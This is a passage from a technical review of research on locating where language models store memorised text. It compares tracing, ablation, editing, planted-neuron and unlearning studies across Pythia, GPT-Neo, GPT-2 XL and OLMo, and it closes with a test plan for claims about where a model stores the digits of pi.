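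The classifiers provide only indirect evidence for this. The tracing method subtracts whatever also counts towards the other categories, so a layer that every kind of text uses in the same way scores low, no matter how necessary it is. Repeated phrases would also produce diagonal lines in text the model had never seen, so the peak at layer 6 may reflect repetition in the passages more than memory. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the attention weights, and suggest repeating Menta and colleagues' experiment separately for guessed and recalled passages.

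Another result suggests that code and repetition do not fully explain the difference between studies. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed code and passages with repeated sequences from their samples, leaving mostly ordinary prose, and still found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation. This filtering removed the most obvious guessed passages, though some of those remaining could still count as guessed under Dentan and colleagues' broader definition.

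### What training changes in the weights

Eichin and colleagues studied how Pythia models learn passages during training, rather than how they recite them afterwards. They used models with 160M to 6.9B parameters. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. For each model they chose 32 memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data and 32 with five or fewer. Two control groups of the same size contained passages with similar numbers of copies that the model had not memorised.

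They split the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from the examples in that step. If *u* is the part of the weight update that comes from one example, its influence on passage *x* is

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\|\Phi(x)\|\,\|u\|\cos\big(\Phi(x), u\big)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. A negative influence means the example lowered the loss. The cosine, which they call alignment, measures how closely the update's direction matches the direction that lowers the passage's loss. The influence is a sum over individual weights, so they could also calculate it for each layer or type of block.

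The published Pythia checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated an update at each checkpoint, with the passages added to the batch. They estimated the scaling the optimiser would have applied to each weight and left out momentum, and they acknowledge that either choice could bias the results.

In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a passage and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for those with few, and about 0.18 for the controls. Alignment was highest in the lower layers and in the MLP blocks. Updates from other training data tended to undo the learning of the frequent passages, mainly in the lowest four layers. Eichin and colleagues suggest that these passages need many copies because the model keeps having to relearn them.

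This interference mostly did not affect the rarer passages, so the two groups differ in how the model learns and retains them. Dentan and colleagues found no special attention pattern for passages with few copies and doubt that memorising them is a separate phenomenon. Both findings can be true, since passages learned differently during training may produce similar attention in the finished model.

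#### Removing the most influential weights

Eichin and colleagues then set to zero the weights whose updates had helped the memorised passages most. In Pythia 1B, zeroing as few as 0.002 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings, or about 16,000, stopped exact recitation. Such small interventions raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1. They tested the effect on the memorised passages they had used to choose the weights, so it may not extend to others.

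Most of the weights removed by the ablation were in attention blocks, although alignment was highest in the MLP blocks. These results are compatible because a block's alignment sums the contributions of all its weights, while the ablation selects the weights with the largest individual influence. Many small contributions in the MLP blocks could add up to more than a few large ones in the attention blocks.

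The embeddings show why measuring influence alone can mislead. Training changed them more than any other part of the model, but removing the most influential embedding weights harmed the model's performance on the control passages as well as the memorised ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the large changes in the embeddings are a side effect of training rather than a cause of recitation.

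They also explain the conflicting studies by suggesting that memorisation is spread across the model, with peaks in particular regions, so differences in text and method are not the only reason for disagreement. Several studies could then be right at once, but this explanation doesn't predict which peak a given method will find. To support it, they cite Verna Dankers's 2026 workshop paper, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*. Dankers's 2025 doctoral thesis of the same title likewise concludes that models implement memorisation over a range of layers and that it is intertwined with generalisation. The thesis studies idioms in translation models and examines layers in text-classification tasks, the subject of *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), by Dankers and Ivan Titov. Learning an unusual label or translation is quite different from reciting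 a passage, so the thesis supports the idea that memorisation is distributed more than it supports any particular set of layers.

### Storing a sequence and retrieving it

A model could store a passage in the weights of low layers and still need attention in high layers to recite it. Eichin and colleagues, who measured training influences, and Menta and colleagues, who bypassed attention, would then have studied different parts of the same process.

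Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, propose a related account in which attention identifies the sequence and MLP blocks store it. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which have no grammar or meaning to help with prediction. Models that had already memorised one set of sequences learned a new set faster, an effect they call meta-memorisation. The effect appeared in both 12-layer and one-layer models, but they studied the separate roles of attention and MLP blocks only in the one-layer models, which have a single attention layer followed by an MLP.

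Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on one set of sequences and then on a second set, after which it had forgotten the first. They combined the attention weights from the end of training with the MLP weights from before the switch to the second set. The combined model predicted the first set with above-chance accuracy, so the old MLP weights held information specific to those sequences, and the new attention weights could still use it. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the opposite combination, which would have shown how much the old attention weights held.

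They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading. The classifier was more than 80 per cent accurate when given the output of the attention layer, but less than 50 per cent when given the output of the MLP. When they froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP on new sequences, the models learned better if their attention output had made sequences easier to tell apart.

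Models with all attention weights fixed at zero failed to learn the sequences, as expected, because the MLP then has only the current bit and its position to work with. The architecture also partly determines the order of the two steps, because attention always comes before the MLP in a one-layer model. The model therefore cannot look something up in the MLP and then use attention to decide what to do with it. These experiments, and Huang and colleagues' finding that Pythia 160M still memorised text with its attention weights frozen, are good evidence that an MLP can store arbitrary strings, but they provide no evidence about which layers of a deep model do so.

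#### From random bits to digits

Random bits are more like the digits of pi than any paragraph is. A random digit carries about 3.32 bits, so a 100-bit sequence holds as much information as about 30 digits. But every training sequence started at the same position, and the attention heads learned to read from fixed positions. Reading this way would be much less useful for recognising pi on web pages.

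The models stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. If a similar rate applied to GPT-2 XL, the 800 digits of pi that AIhub lists among GPT-2's output would use the capacity of roughly 2,700 to 5,300 of its 1.5 billion parameters. Any layer would have room for the string, so its length doesn't indicate where it is stored.

Separating storage from retrieval resolves only part of the conflict, because the evidence on retrieval alone points to both low and high layers. Dentan and colleagues found attention patterns for guessed text in low layers and for recalled text in high ones. In a causal trace of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the transition layers for short non-English strings were only about 7 to 13. The trace shows that the upper layers can complete a string without attending to the damaged token again. They may still need to attend to other tokens, which Menta and colleagues' bypass also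 prevents.

### Gradients, patches and ablation

Different methods can give different results on the same model and text. In Pythia 1B, alignment pointed to MLP blocks, but the ablation removed mostly attention weights. In GPT-Neo 125M, Stoehr and colleagues identified different components with patching than with gradients. Method is therefore the best-supported explanation for at least part of the disagreement.

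Gradients, patching and ablation each test a different kind of change to a model, so they may rank its layers differently.

However, gradients do not always favour low layers, nor does ablation always favour high ones. Eichin and colleagues also set individual attention heads to zero, and removing one head in the first layer of Pythia 1B left only six of the 64 memorised passages extractable. The loss on control passages rose by about 0.25 (a 28 per cent increase in perplexity), so the head also matters for other text. Menta and colleagues damaged their models much more by bypassing a low layer, but this disabled every head in it.

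Ablating either the bottom or the top layers can therefore stop recitation. Menta and colleagues' conclusion differs because they also require the model to keep working otherwise. A layer that is essential for recitation can fail this test because the model's other abilities also depend on it.

### Small and large models

The studies that point to a low attention head used models with at most 1 billion parameters, while those that point to attention in the top layers used models with at least 1.3 billion. Model size could explain some of the difference, but because the two groups' model sizes don't overlap, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of method.

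Eichin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Removing a single head worked in Pythia models up to 1B but not from 1.4B upwards. In those larger models, the attention layers where memorised passages shared the most learning were also higher up. The number of layers cannot be the reason, because Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, but their vectors differ in width. However, the search covered only the heads in three attention layers per model, so it could have missed an important head elsewhere.

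Other results fit less well with a shift towards higher layers in larger models. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers were most involved in learning memorised passages across their range of models, up to 6.9B parameters. If larger models relied more on any single high layer, bypassing that layer should do more to stop recitation in them, but Menta and colleagues found that it did less. Testing the bypass on Pythia 410M would show whether the top layers are just as selective in a model where intervening on a single attention head in a low layer is enough to stop recitation.

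### The layers as fractions of depth

The table gives the main results as percentages of each model's depth, where 0 is the input and 100 is the output of the last layer.

| Study | Model and number of layers | Text | Method | Part of the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M, 12 | Paragraphs, many of them code | Weight gradients | 8–17% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 12 | Injected passages, some shuffled | Swaps between two models | 8–42% |
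| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 16 | Mostly prose | Training influences | 0–25% |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 16 | Mostly prose | Removing one attention head | 0–6% |
| 2022 experiment on short strings | GPT-2 XL, 48 | Non-English strings, including pi | Causal tracing | 15–27% |
| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 12B, 36 | Guessed passages | Classifying attention weights | 14–17% (peak) |
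| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 12B, 36 | Recalled passages | Classifying attention weights | 83–100% |
| Menta and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B, 24 | Memorised passages of all kinds | Bypassing attention | 75–100% |

The percentages for GPT-2 XL show when information about a damaged token reached the final position, while those from Menta and colleagues show where bypassing attention did the least harm to other abilities.

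Layers at the same relative depth in different models may also have different functions. If recognising a phrase took five layers in every model, it would occupy 42 per cent of a 12-layer model but only 10 per cent of GPT-2 XL. Models also differ in the order of operations within a layer. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the MLP block receives the output of attention from the same layer. In Pythia, the two blocks work in parallel on the same input, so the MLP block can use attention's output only from the next layer onwards. GPT-Neo could therefore gather the words of a phrase and look up its continuation within a single layer, while Pythia would need two.

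## How a localisation result is tested

Researchers usually can't check a claimed location against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance where a language model stores a memorised string. Instead, they try to change the model's answer by intervening at that location, to find information they planted themselves, or to remove a passage without harming anything else. Each of these tests can succeed even if the claimed location is wrong.

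### Editing the layer that a trace points to

After tracing GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts in one of its middle MLP blocks. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the block's second weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the trace, although Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and the trace of a single fact can peak in quite different layers.

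Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but many of the facts had their strongest trace in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the highest recovery at any token. They then edited the fact at nine different layers in turn and scored each edit as

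$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{edited}}(o') - P_{\mathrm{original}}(o')}{1 - P_{\mathrm{original}}(o')}$$

where *o′* is the false answer. An edit that raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.97.

If facts were easiest to edit where the causal trace is strongest, the rewrite score would rise with the strength of the trace. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8 per cent.

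These figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, which left very little for the trace to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left more for the trace to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

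Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. This is plausible, because each block adds its output to the same residual stream. On this view, a successful edit shows only that a layer can change the answer, which is true of many layers. They conclude that tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights alters the output. They do not reject tracing, and point out that ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, the position that tracing had identified.

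The same caution applies to memorised paragraphs, including those that Stoehr and colleagues disrupted by retraining selected weights in GPT-Neo 125M.

### Planting a sequence in known weights

One way to test a localisation method is to train a model to memorise a sequence using chosen neurons, then check whether the method finds them. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ends, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of a model's MLP neurons, spread over all layers, and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find the neurons.

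The test covered five localisation methods, but not causal tracing. The simplest ranks neurons by how strongly they are active. A second removes neurons one at a time and measures the loss on the memorised sentence. A third, integrated gradients, adds up gradients as each activation rises from zero to its normal value. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking models. Both learn a mask over all neurons at once that keeps the loss low with as few neurons as possible, and Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

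The table shows results for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) with 0.1 per cent of neurons planted. Recall is the share of planted neurons that are among the neurons a method ranks highest.

| Method | Recall in the top 0.1% | Recall in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 68.0% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 69.5% |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 14.3% | 31.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.7% |
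| Activation strength | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, and each sentence was planted in about 307 of them. The 307 neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest included about 146 of the planted ones on average, whereas a random choice would usually include none. All five methods do better than chance, but even the best one missed more than half of the planted neurons at this cut-off.

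This benchmark cannot settle the disagreement about layers. Each method had to choose the same share of neurons in every layer, so the score measures only whether it finds the right neurons within a layer, not the right layer. Also, ordinary training can change every weight and may not store a memory in a few scattered neurons.

#### Deleting naturally memorised sequences

Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on sequences that the models had memorised in ordinary training. They switched off the neurons that each method had chosen for one sequence and checked whether the model forgot that sequence and still remembered the others. They preferred this to editing because gradient-based editing can produce almost any output even from a badly chosen location, while switching neurons off can erase a sequence only if those neurons matter to it.

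One test removes the selected neurons, supplies the correct text at each step, and counts how many next tokens the model still predicts correctly. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the 0.5 per cent of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7 per cent of the target tokens on average.

All five methods struggled to erase the target sequence without damaging other memorised ones, so the chosen neurons evidently served several sequences at once. Chang and colleagues never removed neurons from the lowest layer, because doing so damaged the recall of every sequence. Including that layer in the test could easily have made it appear to store whichever sequence was being tested.

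Chang and colleagues collected 105 sequences that GPT-2 XL had memorised, including the digits of pi, the presidents in order, the MIT licence, a journalist's email address and a long Coinbase ID. One of their figures illustrates the test with pi, whose continuation changes from 265358979 to 365315879 after the removal. Because one GPT-2 token can hold several digits, they also counted errors character by character. They averaged the results over about 100 sequences, so the average does not show how well any method located pi.

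### Changing the prompt after a removal

A model that no longer recites a passage from one prompt may still recite it from another. Huang and colleagues tested this in the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M, using three methods to remove a memorised 50-token continuation: gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the passage less likely; sparse fine-tuning, the method of Stoehr and colleagues; and pruning, which removes selected neurons, as Chang and colleagues did.

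They then tried about 1,000 altered versions of each 50-token prompt. Some were shifted to begin later in the passage or run up to 20 tokens into the continuation. Others had one word replaced with a similar one. The table shows the average exact match.

| Method of removal | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
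| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The comparison favours the altered prompts, because their figures are the best of about 1,000 attempts, while the original prompt was tried only once. Some rise would occur by chance. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the passages would show how large that rise is.

Chance is a weaker explanation for complete recitation, because a model very seldom guesses 50 tokens in a row. After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model reproduced for all 50 tokens rose from 22 to 56 per cent. These two methods had evidently stopped a particular prompt from triggering recall but left much of the memory intact. Pruning held up better, but the model often repeated itself when the prompt changed, which suggests broader damage.

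#### Suppressing a token and removing a memory

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed the decoding instead of the prompt. Removing a neuron removes everything it adds to the residual stream. Their editing method instead leaves the neuron's activation alone and changes the output vector $v_i$ that the activation multiplies, so that the neuron favours one chosen token less:

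$$\Delta v_i = \delta_i \left(W_U W_U^{\top}\right)^{-1} u_t$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $u_t$ is its column for token *t*, and $\delta_i$ is the requested change in the neuron's support for that token.

The test used 634 continuations of 20 tokens each in OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. These came from 6,831 candidates that looked memorised when the model received the correct text at each step. Fewer than a tenth of the candidates passed a stricter check in which the model had to generate the continuation by itself.

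With at most five changes per passage, the model still produced 14.51 per cent of the continuations under greedy decoding. An earlier method, REVS, left 12.62 per cent with an average of 376 changes. When Hakimi and colleagues counted a passage as recovered if any of 21 outputs, including sampled ones, came close to it, the order reversed, with 24.45 per cent recovered for the new method and 32.02 per cent for REVS. Which removal method looks better can therefore depend on how hard the experimenter tries to get the text back. REVS also did better on the three other models they tried.

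These edits are poor evidence about location. The new method made 84 to 91 per cent of its changes in the top eight layers of OLMo-7B, compared with 48 per cent for REVS, yet both suppressed most of the passages. Success also depended heavily on the token. The formula produces only a fraction of the requested change, and that fraction depends on the token and the unembedding matrix, not on where the passage is stored. In a version that edited one position per passage, all 28 passages where the fraction was typically below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43.36 per cent of those where it was at least 0.20.

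The side effects support the same conclusion. In other contexts where the suppressed tokens were the right answer, damage was 19.31 per cent with five changes per passage, compared with 4.06 per cent for REVS. Scores on general benchmarks moved by less than 0.4 points, so they did not reveal this damage. An edit of this kind could stop GPT-2 XL from reciting pi just by suppressing "265" everywhere. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that the model reproduces less text under the conditions they tested, not that the information is gone.

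#### Removing memorised text in bulk

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the weight matrices that matter little to text in general, without targeting any particular passage, to see which abilities suffered.

For each matrix *W*, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back over about 20 million tokens. The main directions of variation in the activations are the vectors $v_j$, with strengths $\mu_j$, and those in the gradients are $u_i$, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each pair of directions defines one component of the matrix, with a size and an approximate curvature:

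$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Curvature measures how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

Memorised passages depend on the discarded components because the loss on each passage is very sensitive to certain directions that differ from passage to passage. These sensitivities almost disappear in an average over many texts, while those from mechanisms that many texts share add up.

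Applying the edit to the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 of the 32 in OLMo-2 7B reduced exact recitation of memorised training text from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent and raised perplexity on other text from 19.04 to 22.84. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
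| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The harm was quite specific to arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at about 26 per cent. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many of the sums, or that exact calculation may need narrow, rarely used directions in the weights. Their results do not show which explanation is correct.

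This means that a model could fail to recite pi after an edit because the edit damaged number processing in general. Rare facts could also be a misleading comparison. The edit barely affected the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent.

Merullo and colleagues report that shifted prompts recovered far less text after their edit than after the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested. The result is therefore good evidence that much memorised text relies on different directions from logical reasoning. It is weaker evidence that memorised text depends on layers 23 to 25 in particular, because cutting the weakest components of the matrices in layer 21 alone reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent at nearly the same perplexity.

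### Information that is present but unused

A location can also look important because information is present there, whether or not the model uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, built a clear example by training small 10-layer transformers to convert numbers to other bases. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the model has to report

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

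For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15, because 255 divided by 16 is 15 with a remainder. The models answered 99.83 per cent of new combinations correctly.

The formula suggests that a model might compute the quotient $N/B^D$ and pass it on. Probes recovered the quotient from the residual stream at the token for *D* with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2, which seemed to confirm this. To test whether the output positions used the quotient, Darade and Thorat replaced what those positions read from the *D* token with the corresponding information from another prompt.

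The output positions used only the digit position from that token, although the quotient was also available there. When the other prompt had a different *D*, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. When it had a different *N* or *B*, the model's answer never changed, though it should have if the output positions were using the quotient.

Some of the quotient could also be decoded before any training, because a random network mixes its inputs in many ways. Probing an untrained copy is therefore a useful control. The experiment covers a single route in a small model built for the purpose, but *N*, *B* and *D* also mostly stayed separate until the end in a search for a wider circuit.

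Causal tracing avoids part of this problem because it measures an effect on the output. But even when a trace and a probe agree, the model may not be using the information the probe found. For example, a probe can find "265" in the vector at "159", and restoring that vector can recover the digits of pi, while the final position uses only the identity of the chunk "159" from that vector.

### Components that cover for one another

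The opposite error is to dismiss a component because removing it changes little. Other components may make up for the loss, as in the OR arrangement described earlier. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect.

An experimenter can estimate this by removing a component twice. The first time, every later block keeps its output from the clean run, so nothing can compensate. The second time, the later blocks respond normally. If *D* is the fall in the right token's logit in the first case and *T* the fall in the second, the share that the model makes up is

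$$1 - \frac{T}{D}$$

If the fall is 2.0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the model makes up 70 per cent of the first fall. The estimate is imperfect because a component may also act through the later blocks, and holding those blocks fixed hides that part of its effect.

Self-repair may partly explain why removing one neuron at a time did so much worse than Hard Concrete at finding planted neurons in GPT-2 XL. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the memorised sequence, removing one has little effect, so both score low, while a method that chooses neurons together can detect them. But planted neurons with small individual effects would produce the same result, and Chang and colleagues' recall scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

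### A test plan for the digits of pi

Suppose that causal tracing in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, followed by a search for individual neurons, leads to the claim that 200 MLP neurons in layers 8 to 12 store the digits of pi. This example shows which errors each test could detect.

The 200 neurons might process digits in general. To check, the experimenter can train a copy of the model to memorise random digit strings that split into tokens the same way as pi, much as Huang and colleagues injected shuffled text into Pythia. If the neurons are specific to pi, removing them from this copy should stop it from reproducing pi but not the random strings.

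Strings of random digits can be used to test whether causal tracing locates where a model stores a memorised sequence. The experimenter trains two copies of the model on the same strings, updating only the MLP weights in layers 8 to 12 of one copy and only those in layers 30 to 34 of the other. If both copies learn the strings and their traces look the same, the traces show where the digits pass through the model but cannot support a claim about where it stores them.

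Repeating the trace with different types of corruption would show whether the corruption itself created a peak. The experimenter should compare traces that add noise to "159", replace it with several other three-digit tokens, or replace the opening of pi with that of *e*. A peak that appears only with noise probably reflects the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

Patching in both directions guards against wrongly discarding neurons that work only together with others, or that other neurons can replace. For replaceable neurons, comparing the effect of patching with and without the later blocks held fixed would show how much the model compensates.

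The neurons might also matter only for the prompt used in the search. To check this, the experimenter should first find which stretches of pi GPT-2 XL can continue from a prompt that starts partway through the digits, then choose the neurons using half of those starting points and test them on the other half. Moving some starting points by one digit also tests the neurons on a different split of the digits into tokens. If removing the neurons stops recitation only when the prompt is "3.14", they probably help the model recognise the opening rather than store the later digits.

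Removing any 200 neurons from the lower layers might disturb a long exact recitation. The experimenter should therefore draw, say, 999 random sets of 200 neurons from the same layers, with similar activation strengths, and remove each in turn on the held-out prompts. If *b* of *m* random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

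If removing any of 999 random sets of neurons has less effect than removing the chosen set, the p-value is 0.001. The random sets should match the chosen set in activation strength because many neurons are barely active on any given prompt, and removing those instead would make the chosen set look special too easily.

Finally, the experimenter needs to measure what else the model loses when the neurons are removed. The comparison should include the digits of *e*, other fixed strings such as ".co.uk", common and rare facts, two-digit sums, and texts in which "265" is correct for some other reason. Suppose that removing the neurons cuts next-token accuracy from 100 to 10 per cent for pi, from 100 to 30 per cent for *e*, and from 80 to 40 per cent for the sums. The neurons would pass the comparison with random sets, but the claim that they store pi would be wrong or at least much too narrow.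 If accuracy on *e* and the sums stayed within a few points of the original scores, the claim would be much stronger.
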